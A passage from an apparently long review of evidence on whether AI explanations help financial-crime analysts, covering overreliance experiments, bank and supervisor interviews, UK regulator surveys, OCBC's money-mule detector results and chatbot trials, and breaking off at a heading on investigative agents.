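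Haag measured only decision accuracy, not time, mental effort, confidence or trust calibration (how well people's trust matches the system's actual reliability). The analysis also excluded experiments that showed explanations only after a decision, to inform the next one, so it is a poor test of long-term learning.

### Earlier syntheses

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had pooled nine articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Haag reports that they also found a small benefit from explanations over AI advice alone, but that it was not statistically significant. Haag's estimate was more precise because the sample was larger, but it was not much bigger.

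*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (standardized mean difference 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). Providing an explanation or a confidence level with the AI made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both.

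That advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that included explanations with experiments that did not, and the two sets may have differed in many other ways. Haag's comparison is stronger because people with and without explanations did the same task in the same experiment. The three syntheses also share some studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

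Vaccaro and colleagues did find that it mattered who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with an SMD of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, with an SMD of −0.54. They illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
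|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. If so, a bank should first find out whether its analysts outperform the model on the alerts they receive. If they do not, explanations are less likely to help, because the analysts may lack the knowledge to recognise a bad reason.

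### Who feels responsible for the decision?

An analyst who thinks of a decision as the system's may check it less carefully. Matschak and colleagues tested this with 200 people recruited online. Each person judged whether twelve cars were worth more or less than $15,000. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer, but they were never told whether they were right. About half (102) also saw a SHAP explanation.

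The model was originally 98% accurate, which would have produced too few errors to study, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until it was right only half the time. Over twelve cars, participants abandoned a correct answer to follow wrong advice about 1.0 times on average, and corrected a mistake by following right advice 0.6 times. The advice therefore left them slightly worse off.

After the twelve tasks, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then fitted a statistical model of how these ratings related to the decisions. The coefficients appear to be in standard deviations. For example, 0.796 means that a rise of one standard deviation in perceived transparency went with a rise of about 0.8 standard deviations in trust.

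| Link in the model | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing explanations → perceived transparency | 0.192 | 0.006 |
| Perceived transparency → trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 | below 0.001 |
| Perceived transparency → responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.664 | below 0.001 |
| Trust → adopting wrong advice | 0.265 | 0.019 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI → adopting wrong advice | 0.327 | below 0.001 |
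| Perceived transparency → adopting wrong advice, directly | −0.255 | 0.045 |

Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives the indirect effects of perceived transparency on adopting wrong advice:

- Through trust: 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211
- Through responsibility: 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217
- Direct: −0.255
- Total: 0.211 + 0.217 − 0.255 = 0.173

The total is positive (p = 0.015), so people who found the AI more transparent adopted more wrong advice overall. They also adopted more right advice (total 0.174, p = 0.037), although no single path to that outcome was significant. One would expect both increases if transparency mainly persuades people to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong.

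These totals describe people who perceived the AI as transparent, which is different from being shown an explanation. Only the explanation was assigned at random, and it correlated weakly with trust (0.097), assigning responsibility to the AI (0.100) and adopting wrong advice (0.105). In a sample of 200, a correlation must be at least about 0.14 to be significant at the 5% level. The experiment therefore shows that explanations made the AI seem more transparent, but not that they made people adopt more wrong advice.

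The rest of the model is based on correlations between ratings and behaviour, which could have other causes. A generally trusting person might rate the AI as transparent and competent and also follow its advice. Behaviour could also have affected the ratings, because participants filled in the questionnaire after making their decisions. Someone who had often followed the AI might have rated it as competent or responsible to justify having done so.

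The direct benefit of transparency is the least secure result. Perceived transparency had a small positive correlation with adopting wrong advice (0.139). The coefficient turns negative only when the model controls for trust and for how much responsibility people assigned to the AI. But people who found the AI transparent usually trusted it more as well, so few people rated it high on one and low on the other.

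Researchers could better test felt responsibility by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants that they would have to justify their decisions to someone, then checking whether this group adopted wrong advice less often. Matschak and colleagues recommend related safeguards, such as a reminder that the final decision is the user's and a required justification whenever someone switches to the AI's answer, but they did not test either one.

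### Making mistakes easier to see

If people skip explanations because checking them is too much work, making them easier to check should reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the screen also highlighted the AI's path, which ran through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

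In the first experiment, the highlighted path reduced overreliance and raised accuracy in the largest mazes, on a 50-by-50 grid, but did not clearly reduce overreliance in small or medium ones. Following a highlighted line through a large maze is far easier than searching for the route, whereas a small maze takes so little effort to solve that the path saves hardly any work.

The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers wrote the path out as a list of steps ("left, up, right"), people followed wrong advice about as often as they did with no explanation. The list contained the same information as the highlighted path, but readers had to trace it onto the maze themselves. These lists are very different from the fluent case summaries that language models write, but the result suggests that a bank should link each statement in a summary to the record behind it, so that the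 analyst does not have to search for it.

When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong advice. Only 15 people saw this version, and each was shown three wrong answers, so the result covers about 45 decisions. The colouring also depends on software that can recognise the mistake. Such software could reject the answer itself, as the checking program built by Torres and colleagues does when an amount conflicts with the records, so analysts are needed for the mistakes that software cannot recognise.

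In a further experiment, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they followed wrong advice less often when the reward was higher. Overreliance therefore depends partly on whether checking is worth the effort. Analysts whose managers judge them mainly on speed have a reason to skip checks, however clear the explanation is.

The maze experiments are the best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but they tested unusually good explanations. Whenever the AI's answer was wrong, its explanation contained a visible error that proved it. A feature attribution rarely gives a fraud analyst such clear evidence that the model is wrong.

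### Making people think before they see the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) kept the explanations the same and varied how participants accessed them. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour.

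Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence level. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before accepting advice. One had them decide first and then let them revise their answer, one made them wait 30 seconds, and one showed the advice only if they clicked a button.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
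|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice at once, and about 67% of the time with the forcing designs. They apparently also became slightly less willing to follow good advice, which cancelled most of the gain.

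The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a delay or a button. It also does not show what the explanations contributed, because every participant who had AI advice could also see them.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Across the experiment, higher trust in the AI and a stronger preference for the system were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. A bank that chooses a dashboard by asking analysts which they like best may pick the one that makes the AI's errors hardest to catch.

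The benefit also varied with how much participants enjoyed demanding mental work, which Buçinca and colleagues measured. Participants who enjoyed it more and those who enjoyed it less both became better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But only those who enjoyed it more improved significantly at the full task, which included choosing the best replacement.

### Explaining credit decisions

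The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published the largest of these experiments. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to judge five credit decisions as if they were the applicant. Participants saw the applicant's profile, the decision and one of four kinds of explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision.

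Two of the decisions were correct. One rejection was based on wrong data, because the algorithm had recorded a debt-collection account when the applicant's profile showed none. Another rejection was based on a single fact and ignored favourable ones, including an income of £180,000. The last decision ignored relevant facts, such as an income of £280,000.

| Explanation | Challenged the wrong data | Challenged reliance on one fact | Challenged the missing facts | Felt confident they could challenge errors |
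|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data available to the algorithm | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Inputs used, with their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Inputs used, with importance, sources and averages | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

Explaining how the algorithm worked made it slightly easier for people to spot wrong data but harder for them to challenge faulty reasoning. Adding the exact rule to an otherwise identical explanation lowered the share of people who challenged reliance on one fact from 71% to 59%. People who saw more about how the algorithm worked were more confident that they could challenge a bad decision, but on average they were worse at judging the decisions.

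Belton and colleagues suggest that such explanations lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule rather than whether the rule is sensible. The experiment's results fit this account but could not test it directly. An analyst who sees "new device, large amount, new address" might do the same. All three are easy to confirm, and doing so can feel like checking the alert, even though an honest customer could match them too.

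More than 90% of participants in every group accepted the one correct rejection, so those who saw all the data were probably not just more suspicious in general. But a single case is weak evidence, particularly if the applicant was obviously a poor risk.

The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it compares explanations with each other but cannot show whether any of them helped. Each kind of error appeared in only one case. The researchers used their own simplified model of missed payments to decide which rejections were wrong, but a cautious lender might defend refusing someone with a recent debt-collection account. Participants could prove the error from the screen only in the wrong-data case.

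### What carries over to alert review

The small average effect of feature attributions on accuracy probably carries over to transaction monitoring. The experiments with fraud analysts and alert reviewers, which Haag's analysis does not include, also found little or no improvement over the score alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in results between types of participant, but people in a particular job could still differ.

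The findings on overreliance are harder to transfer to transaction monitoring because the AI in these experiments was wrong so often, in 20% of the mazes, 25% of the meals and half the cars. In money-laundering review, most alerts are false, so analysts get used to closing them. The advice most likely to cause unnoticed harm is a low score or a recommendation to close the alert, since it matches what the analyst already expects. It will also usually be right, which gives the analyst little reason to check it and little practice at recognising exceptions.

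Rare errors also reduce the benefit of making people think first. Suppose software recommends closing 9,000 alerts and is wrong about 100 of them. If the rates from the meal experiment applied, designs that force analysts to think first would reduce the share of wrong advice they follow by 16 percentage points and the share of right advice by about 5. The analysts would catch 16 more of the 100 bad closures but needlessly investigate about 445 of the 8,900 sound ones. That is about 28 needless investigations for each extra catch, compared with roughly one in the experiment. Trained analysts would have different rates, but needless investigations would still far outnumber extra catches unless they rejected almost no good advice.

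An analyst also cannot make a fully independent decision first, because the alert itself shows that the software found something suspicious. The bank could hide the score and explanation until the analyst has recorded a view, but to hide the alert, it would have to mix in cases that the software did not flag. Either measure takes time, so it makes most sense for a random sample of alerts or for those where a mistake would be most expensive.

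Practice could change the results in either direction. Participants in the meal experiment worked for about 15 minutes, and those in the car experiment took about 14 minutes to judge all twelve cars. An analyst who sees hundreds of explanations may learn which ones to take seriously or stop reading them. Money-laundering analysts seldom get feedback, so they are closer to the participants who judged cars without learning whether they were right.

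Felt responsibility is the most uncertain of these effects outside the laboratory. Someone guessing a car's price online loses nothing by blaming the AI, but an analyst whose name is on the file may have to defend the decision to a manager. That could encourage more careful checking, or it could make the AI's recommendation a more attractive excuse, particularly if the bank asks analysts to justify disagreeing with the software but not agreeing with it.

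## Interviews and surveys: what analysts, banks and supervisors say they need

In experiments, researchers choose the explanations and observe what people do with them. Interviews can show which explanations people want and why they ignore the ones they get. In banks, the answers seem to depend largely on who has to defend the decision afterwards, and that responsibility is hard to reproduce in an online task.

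### One model, two uses

Gerlings and Constantiou spent two years with the European bank whose random forest gave alerts a risk score. Gerlings held 23 interviews between August 2020 and August 2021 with developers, model validators, investigators and risk managers, and also observed daily meetings and collected emails and chat messages. The bank was testing two uses of the score: closing the lowest-scoring alerts automatically, and showing the score to investigators and "capacity planners" (the staff who assign alerts).

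The bank deliberately hid the automatic closing from investigators. A data scientist said it didn't really matter whether investigators understood the model, although they had often said they would like to. The developers, not the investigators, were accountable for these closures, and they had a monitoring display that showed error rates, shifts in the incoming data and unusual predictions.

Alerts closed by the model caused problems when someone had to review them later. Investigators explained in a comment why they had closed an alert, but the model recorded only a score. Case investigators sometimes had to re-examine these alerts as part of a larger case, and one called this repeat work the system's main risk. Auditors and the financial supervisor also sampled customers and could ask about the outcome of a single alert. A score would not have explained that outcome, and one data scientist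 doubted that anyone could say exactly why the model had closed some alerts and not others.

When the bank showed the score instead, investigators made every decision themselves. They became responsible for closing alerts and began to need explanations that only auditors and case investigators had needed before.

| Group | What they needed when software closed alerts | What they needed when staff saw the score |
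|---|---|---|
| Developers | Error rates and data checks, to answer for the closures | The same checks, to maintain the score |
| Capacity planners | Reasons for closures and closure rates for each rule, mainly for audits | What a score means and why some are so low |
| Investigators | Little, because they never saw the closed alerts | Why a score is high and where to look in the file |
| Auditors and supervisors | Why the model closed a particular alert | How the model works in general |

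Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that explanations are needed by whichever group inside the bank answers for the outcome. This is plausible, but the two arrangements differed in more than who was responsible. Investigators could see a score in only one of them, and people rarely ask about a number they have never seen. The evidence about some groups is also second-hand. A data scientist, not an investigator, said that investigators worried only about decisions made by people. The list of interviewees does not mention auditors or outside supervisors, so the account of their needs comes from bank staff who deal with them.

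### What investigators said about seeing a score

The interface labelled the scores high, medium or low. One investigator had never looked closely at the numbers but said the label "influences me quite a bit", because a high priority seemed like something to take into account. Another thought a score might help some colleagues decide, but might also bias them towards the model's output. Gerlings and Constantiou see a risk that investigators will put little effort into low-scoring alerts and a lot into high-scoring ones.

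A capacity planner worried that investigators might waste time puzzling over a high score that came with no reason. Another comment from the planners was "I don't know the meaning of the scores". Yet when a planner heard that an update might remove the score from the screen, they replied, "Don't take it away". Planners used the score to send out the most promising alerts first. It can therefore help sort alerts even if it harms the review of each one, and a bank could show it to planners but hide it from investigators.

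Gerlings and Constantiou suggest either hiding the score from investigators or adding an explanation, for example from LIME. They think an explanation in familiar terms may reduce bias, but the bank had not tested this. In the fraud experiments, explanations raised analysts' confidence without improving their decisions, which gives little reason to expect less bias. Adding a reason such as "because of cash withdrawals" to a "high priority" label could sway an investigator even more than the label alone.

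Investigators may also want information that the model doesn't use, which a faithful explanation of the model therefore can't include. One investigator described looking at where a customer lives and which shops they use, and assumed that the model considered only transactions. If that assumption is right, even a perfect explanation of the model would leave out what this investigator considers most informative, and the bank would have to show it separately.

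Many researchers argue that explanations are needed because staff distrust AI. Gerlings and Constantiou found no such distrust among investigators or planners, possibly because the model reduced their workload without interfering with the rest of their work. But the investigators never saw the alerts that the model closed, so they had little chance to notice its mistakes, and their lack of complaints is weak evidence that they considered it competent.

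### What banks think supervisors want

Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, compared the views of banks and supervisors in the Netherlands. They interviewed 21 employees, in seven interviews at three large banks and six at two supervisory authorities, and then discussed the findings with all five organisations together. One of the researchers worked at DNB, the Dutch central bank, which is also a supervisor. The interviews covered consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering.

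Two of the banks described their systems for detecting money laundering. At one, a model flagged suspicious payments in correspondent banking, where one bank handles payments for another, and investigators used SHAP to see which inputs mattered most. The other bank combined its rules with several models. One filtered out false alerts from the rules, another scored customers, and a third looked for unusual behaviour without learning from labelled cases. Its analysts also saw the most relevant inputs and compared them with other sources. Separate quality assurance staff assessed the quality of the models' output.

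Both banks considered the investigator the main person who needed an explanation. To find out what supervisors needed, Kuiper and colleagues used a list of ten kinds of information. They asked the supervisors which ones mattered for their work, and asked the banks which ones they thought mattered to supervisors. These were the answers for money laundering:

| Kind of information | Supervisors | One bank | Other bank |
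|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a particular outcome | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data and inputs behind an outcome | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training and test data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Performance and accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design principles and rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design and testing process | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Handling of feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training of explainers | Yes | No | Yes |
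| People involved in building and introducing the system | Yes | No | Partly |
| People accountable for the system | Yes | No | Yes |

Kuiper and colleagues conclude that supervisors want a broader explanation than banks expect. The table supports this for one bank, but the other bank's answers almost match the supervisors'. Banks also differed in consumer credit, where one agreed with the supervisors on all ten items and another on six. With so few banks, the disagreement between them stands out as much as their disagreement with the supervisors.

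The supervisors also chose every item in all three areas. This created no work for them, because banks would have to produce the information. Asking them to rank the items, or to say which ones they had requested in their last few inspections, would have been more revealing. Kuiper and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may look larger than it is, partly because the bank staff may have known less about the law.

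It is surprising that one bank answered "no" on reasons for a particular outcome, since both banks gave their investigators such reasons. The bank may have thought that a supervisor would not be interested in them, but at the bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied, the supervisor could ask about them.

Kuiper and colleagues interviewed technical experts and people in governance roles, such as compliance officers and model owners, but no investigators. The interviewees said that investigators are trained to understand the model's output, but the study does not report whether investigators read the SHAP output or how they used it.

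Banks can also have reasons to explain less. In the consumer credit interviews, one bank described a model that marked mortgage applications with traffic-light colours. The bank gave the staff who used it little detail about how it worked, so that they could not game it.

### Accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding

The interviews in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* are more recent. The researchers spoke to 20 people for 30 to 60 minutes each between April and November 2025. Ten worked at banks, five at AI vendors, and the rest at consultancies, development banks and an electronic money firm. Two had internal control roles. Nobody on the list of participants worked for a supervisory authority, although the abstract mentions regulators.

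Participants ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed by importance and explained their choices in interviews. The researchers did not calculate average ranks, which was sensible because averages could have understated the importance of compliance. Some participants ranked it low because they took it for granted that a bank must comply.

Participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system must meet before a bank will consider it. Ease of understanding then determined whether anyone used it. A system needs all three, but improving one can make another harder to achieve. The researchers call this a "trilemma", although that term usually means having to give up one of three goals. A more complex model may catch more crime but be harder to defend to a supervisor, and some participants would accept a less accurate model if they could explain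 it. An explanation can also be easy to understand but wrong, which one participant considered worse than an inaccurate model alone.

Several participants said SHAP was not intuitive for users. One bank developer had shown SHAP charts to business colleagues, who were used to regression coefficients (fixed weights that apply to every case). "The business would not understand it," the developer said. The developer then sorted the inputs by hand into those that raised the score steadily, those that lowered it and those with a more complicated effect. A participant from an AI vendor used language models to put Shapley values into plain words, and another vendor employee warned that someone has to keep checking the results.

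That example came from credit scoring, and few of the others concerned transaction monitoring. In one that did, a participant from the electronic money firm said that financial crime investigators had to clear cases within one to three days. Investigators working to that deadline are unlikely to pay much attention to an explanation they can't understand without further help.

Two employees of one bank also disagreed with the Dutch supervisors about which models are allowed. They said that European authorities did not permit black-box models, such as neural networks, in decision-making. The supervisors told Kuiper and colleagues that they did not, in principle, restrict the type of AI, and that a bank could use any kind of model to detect money laundering if it could explain the model properly. The disagreement may come partly from credit, where much stricter rules on bank capital have kept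 most banks using simple models. Kuiper and colleagues also describe a standoff in which banks wait to hear what supervisors will allow while supervisors wait to see what banks will build. A bank that wrongly believes a model is forbidden will tell an interviewer that it needs a simpler one.

Demand for explanations also depends on whether regulators ask for them. A vendor executive in an Asian market with lighter regulation said that regulators there rarely asked how the model worked. If demand came mainly from analysts who needed explanations to do their jobs, it would depend less on the regulator.

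### How well firms say they understand their AI

The newest survey by regulators is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank of England ran with the FCA and published in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Participation was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), so firms more interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

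Respondents knew much less about systems they had bought than about those they had built. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports these results:

| Survey result | Share |
|---|---|
| Deep knowledge of AI systems developed in-house | 77% |
| Deep knowledge of third-party AI systems | 24% |
| Rely on vendor assurance and contracts for third-party systems | 81% |
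| Name limited transparency as a major constraint on third-party AI | 34% |

Each firm decided for itself what counted as deep knowledge, and firms have a reason to look competent in front of their regulators, so the 77% may be too high. The 24% is more believable because firms were reporting something awkward to admit.

The gap matters more as firms buy more of their important systems. Third-party AI made up 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. The regulators caution against direct comparisons between years because the respondents and the scope changed, so some of the increase may reflect those changes.

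The 2024 survey, which covered 118 firms according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, asked about understanding in a different way. Tech Monitor reports that 46% had only a partial understanding of the AI they used and 34% a complete one, and that understanding was weakest at firms that relied on third-party systems. Most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). Sharing accountability may be reasonable for a large system, but a customer who asks who is responsible for a blocked payment could get several different names.

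These surveys cover every kind of AI that financial firms use, including coding assistants, so they do not show how well firms understand their transaction monitoring. If the same gap exists there, a bank that bought its software may not know which comparison group the dashboard's attributions use, or be able to rerun the model with an input removed. The bank would then have to trust the vendor that the reasons it shows analysts are correct.

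The surveys also covered firms rather than analysts. They measured knowledge, which does not establish trust, because a compliance department can understand a system well and have good reasons to distrust it.

### What people can report about their own work

Interviews are good at uncovering needs that an experiment would miss. For example, an accuracy test would not have revealed that an automatically closed alert lacks the comment the next investigator needs. Interviews also show which words people understand and why they reject a tool, as with the business staff who expected regression coefficients.

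Interviews and surveys are much weaker evidence about whether a tool works. The investigator's statement that priority labels were influential is credible, partly because it was not flattering, but it does not show how many more alerts this person escalated because of the label, or whether those extra escalations were right. Colleagues who believe the label has no effect on them may be mistaken. The bank could have measured the effect by hiding the label on a random half of alerts and comparing how often investigators escalated alerts in each half and how long they took.

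*Trade-offs in Financial AI* notes that interviewees may also leave out abandoned projects and unreported compliance problems. People who recommend explanation tools for a living, including the study's five vendor employees, have even less reason to mention tools that staff stopped using.

### Does everyone mean the same thing by "explainable"?

Kuiper and colleagues found that most of their interviewees, especially the technical ones, associated explainable AI with tools such as SHAP, while the supervisors understood the term more broadly. The researchers therefore propose two terms. "AI model explainability" covers how inputs lead to an output, and "AI system explainability" covers the process around the model, including who is responsible for data quality.

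Suppose a model had automatically closed an earlier alert on the building firm, before anyone asked about the loan. Several people might now want an explanation:

- A developer wants to know which inputs kept the score low. An attribution method can answer this, within the limits that technical tests have found.
- A case investigator wants to know whether the five loan payments had already arrived and whether the model took them into account. An attribution that lists only cash withdrawals would not say.
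- A capacity planner wants to know how often the model closes alerts from the same rule. This takes a table of past closures.
- A supervisor may want all of this, and also the name of the person who approved the closing threshold and the results of the checks on closed alerts.

A vendor could truthfully call the system explainable even if it met only the developer's needs. It would be more useful for a bank to specify what each user needs to know. "The model must be explainable" is almost impossible to test, but a bank can easily check whether a case investigator can find out within five minutes why the software closed an earlier alert.

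Regulators' emphasis may also be shifting. In 2021, the people Kuiper and colleagues interviewed saw the human reviewer as an extra safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, were suggesting that overall accountability mattered more than having a person in the loop. An explanation beside each alert does little to establish that accountability unless the bank can also show who approved the system and who checks its results.

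## Trials of AI assistants and results from live monitoring systems

Live systems handle far more alerts than any experiment, and their analysts deal with real customers and deadlines. But a bank usually changes several other things when it introduces a new system, and it can't count the criminals it misses.

### One month at OCBC

OCBC, the Singapore bank behind the money-mule detector in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, has also published results from one month in production with three full-time analysts. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but the analysts have time to investigate only about 100. Cases scoring 0.8 or more become alerts, which analysts see with the language model's summaries.

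| | Old rules | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | 211 | 302 |
| Share confirmed as mules (yield) | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules (alerts × yield) | about 129 | about 269 |

The figures for the old rules combine five separate reports, some of which may have done much better than 61%. The bank's researchers also write that analysts reviewed 100 cases a week for four weeks. That would make 400 alerts instead of 302, and they do not explain the difference. Still, a 28-point gap on this many alerts is too large to be chance.

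The analysts liked the summaries. An earlier version had shown them the score with a chart of SHAP values, which they found slow to read. They said the summaries let them quickly judge whether an alert was plausible and showed them "specific non-financial red flags that we may not typically monitor". They also saw a use for alerts on customers who had moved little money so far, because they could watch these accounts for a few weeks instead of dismissing the alerts.

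These results don't show that the summaries helped catch mules. OCBC replaced its old rules with a new model and introduced a new explanation at the same time, and the model had already chosen the customers before the language model wrote about them. If OCBC had shown its analysts the same 302 alerts with only a score, the yield might still have been 89%. The researchers attribute the higher yield to the model's ability to combine many inputs. Based on feedback sessions, they credit the summaries with persuading analysts to adopt the system. They give no yield or review time for the earlier version with the SHAP chart, which would have been a useful comparison.

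The summaries could also have raised the yield without helping to find more criminals. An alert counts as confirmed when an analyst decides that the customer is a mule, and the analyst reads a list of red flags before deciding. If reading the list makes analysts more likely to label doubtful cases as mules, the yield rises. The researchers acknowledge that summaries may influence analysts' judgement, but did not measure how much.

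No bank or supervisor appears to have published a live comparison in which only the explanation changed. OCBC could run one by showing summaries on a random half of its alerts and asking a second analyst, who sees neither the score nor the summary, to judge all of them. With 302 alerts a month, the margin of error on the difference in yield between the halves would be about 7 percentage points after one month and 3 after six.

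### A higher yield with fewer launderers caught

Yield is easy to measure, so banks and vendors often quote it. It can rise sharply while a system gets worse at catching criminals. Suppose a bank has 100 launderers among its customers and replaces its old system with a more selective one:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 200 | 60 |
| Launderers caught | 60 | 54 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 140 | 6 |
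| Launderers missed | 40 | 46 |
| Yield | 30% | 90% |
| Recall | 60% | 54% |

The yield triples and analysts have 140 fewer alerts to review, but the bank now catches 54 launderers instead of 60. It could notice that drop, but it could not calculate either recall figure.

The new system may still be better. Suppose the bank lowers the alert threshold and also reviews the 60 customers with the next-highest scores, of whom 12 are launderers. It now catches 66 launderers with 120 alerts, more than the old system caught with 200. A fair comparison therefore gives both systems the same number of alerts, or at least reports the number of confirmed cases beside the yield. OCBC reported enough to calculate its number of confirmed cases, which roughly doubled.

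### Why missed crime stays hidden

OCBC's researchers also report a recall of 82%, but they measured it only on reviewed cases, so mules nobody investigated don't count as missed. Suppose the model scores 25,000 customers in a week, and analysts investigate 100 and confirm 89 as mules. If only 4 in every 1,000 of the remaining customers were also mules, the bank would have missed about 100, and its true recall would be 47%.

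The problem can grow over time because OCBC, like many banks, uses confirmed cases to retrain its model. Mules with low scores are rarely reviewed, so they rarely become training examples, and the next version of the model may overlook the same kind of customer. The limitations the researchers list include undetected mules, late police filings and disagreement among analysts about borderline cases.

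Alerts that an analyst closes are nearly as hard to learn from. Banks seldom reopen them, and the authorities seldom report what became of a case, so a bank may never hear that it cleared a launderer. The main safeguard is quality control, in which a colleague checks a sample of closed cases. According to Bretton's *AI-native managed services for AML*, a typical outsourcing firm samples 5–15% of cases. Bretton sells a competing service, so it has a reason to make that share look low.

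Even a reasonable sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Suppose analysts close 10,000 alerts, 100 of them wrongly, and the bank rechecks one in ten. The sample will contain about 10 wrong closures. If the checkers notice half of them, the bank will estimate an error rate of 0.5%, when the true rate is 1%. With so few errors, the range of uncertainty is about 0.2% to 1.2%, so the bank probably couldn't tell if a better explanation prevented a fifth of the wrong closures. A checker who reads the same persuasive summary as the first analyst may also make the same mistake.

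### A chatbot for compliance staff in Georgia

Controlled trials avoid some of these problems because the researcher can know the right answers. For a master's dissertation, *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Bagashvili (2025) tested a language-model chatbot with 52 compliance staff at a bank in Georgia. The staff summarised a contract in Slovak, prepared a company profile from a Russian document, searched for negative news about a company and checked the background of someone who wanted to open an account. None of these tasks involved reviewing a monitoring alert, and two used foreign-language documents, which give a language model an obvious advantage.

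| Average per task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 28.5 | 13.8 |
| Accuracy | 78.3% | 83.9% |
| Corrections needed | 1.23 | 0.71 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.20 | 4.23 |

The accuracy score combined the number of correct identifications with the completeness of the summary. Bagashvili does not give a marking scheme or say whether the markers knew which answers came from staff with AI. Language models write long, fluent summaries, so a marker could rate them as more complete even when a detail was wrong.

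It is also unclear whether the same people worked both with and without AI. The abstract describes two separate groups, one with AI and one without, but the methods chapter describes a crossover, in which each person did two tasks with AI and two by hand. Bagashvili used paired tests, which compare matched results, usually from the same person, and so suit the crossover but not two separate groups. The number of results fits either design, because 52 people doing two tasks each way would produce 104 results per condition, and so would 26 people per group doing all four tasks. The timetable labels the October sessions "AI" and the November sessions "Non-AI", which fits separate groups better.

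Even if the trial was a crossover, each pair compares different tasks, such as a Slovak contract with AI and a Russian document without it. Differences in difficulty should roughly cancel out because the two halves of the staff swapped tasks. But the test treats the 104 pairs as independent, although they come from only 52 people. In the worst case, where a person's second pair adds no information, the p-value for accuracy rises from 0.012 to about 0.08, which is no longer significant. The time saving is so large that it would easily remain significant after this correction.

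The trial compared using AI with not using it, so none of its results can be attributed to explanations. One participant wrote that the tools saved time but sometimes lost context, and that correcting the errors took extra effort.

### Writing rules and drafting reports

Nguyen's (2025) Utrecht University thesis, *Enhancing Decision-Making in Anti-Money Laundering with Explainable AI (XAI) Visualization*, deals more directly with explanations but had only 10 participants. They used a prototype to write labelling functions, short rules that mark many transactions at once as suspicious or normal. Some had help from a language model, and the others formed a control group. The group with the language model finished sooner and rated the tool easier to use.

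With so few people, one quick worker can change a group's average, and a rule written quickly is not necessarily a good one. The interviews are more informative. Participants who were unsure how to write a rule wanted to know why the AI had suggested the one it did, while others found the suggestions simplistic once they understood the data themselves. The value of an explanation may therefore depend on how much the analyst already knows, which an average over a mixed team would not show.

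Language models can also draft suspicious activity reports. For *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators at a global financial technology company rated such drafts. They gave the drafts an average of 70% for completeness, rising to 87% for some types of crime, and estimated the time saved at 61%. These figures are the investigators' opinions, and nobody compared the finished reports with ones written from scratch. Omissions may also matter more than the completeness score suggests, because an investigator editing a draft can see a wrong date but has to think of a missing transaction unprompted.

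### Agents that investigate alerts

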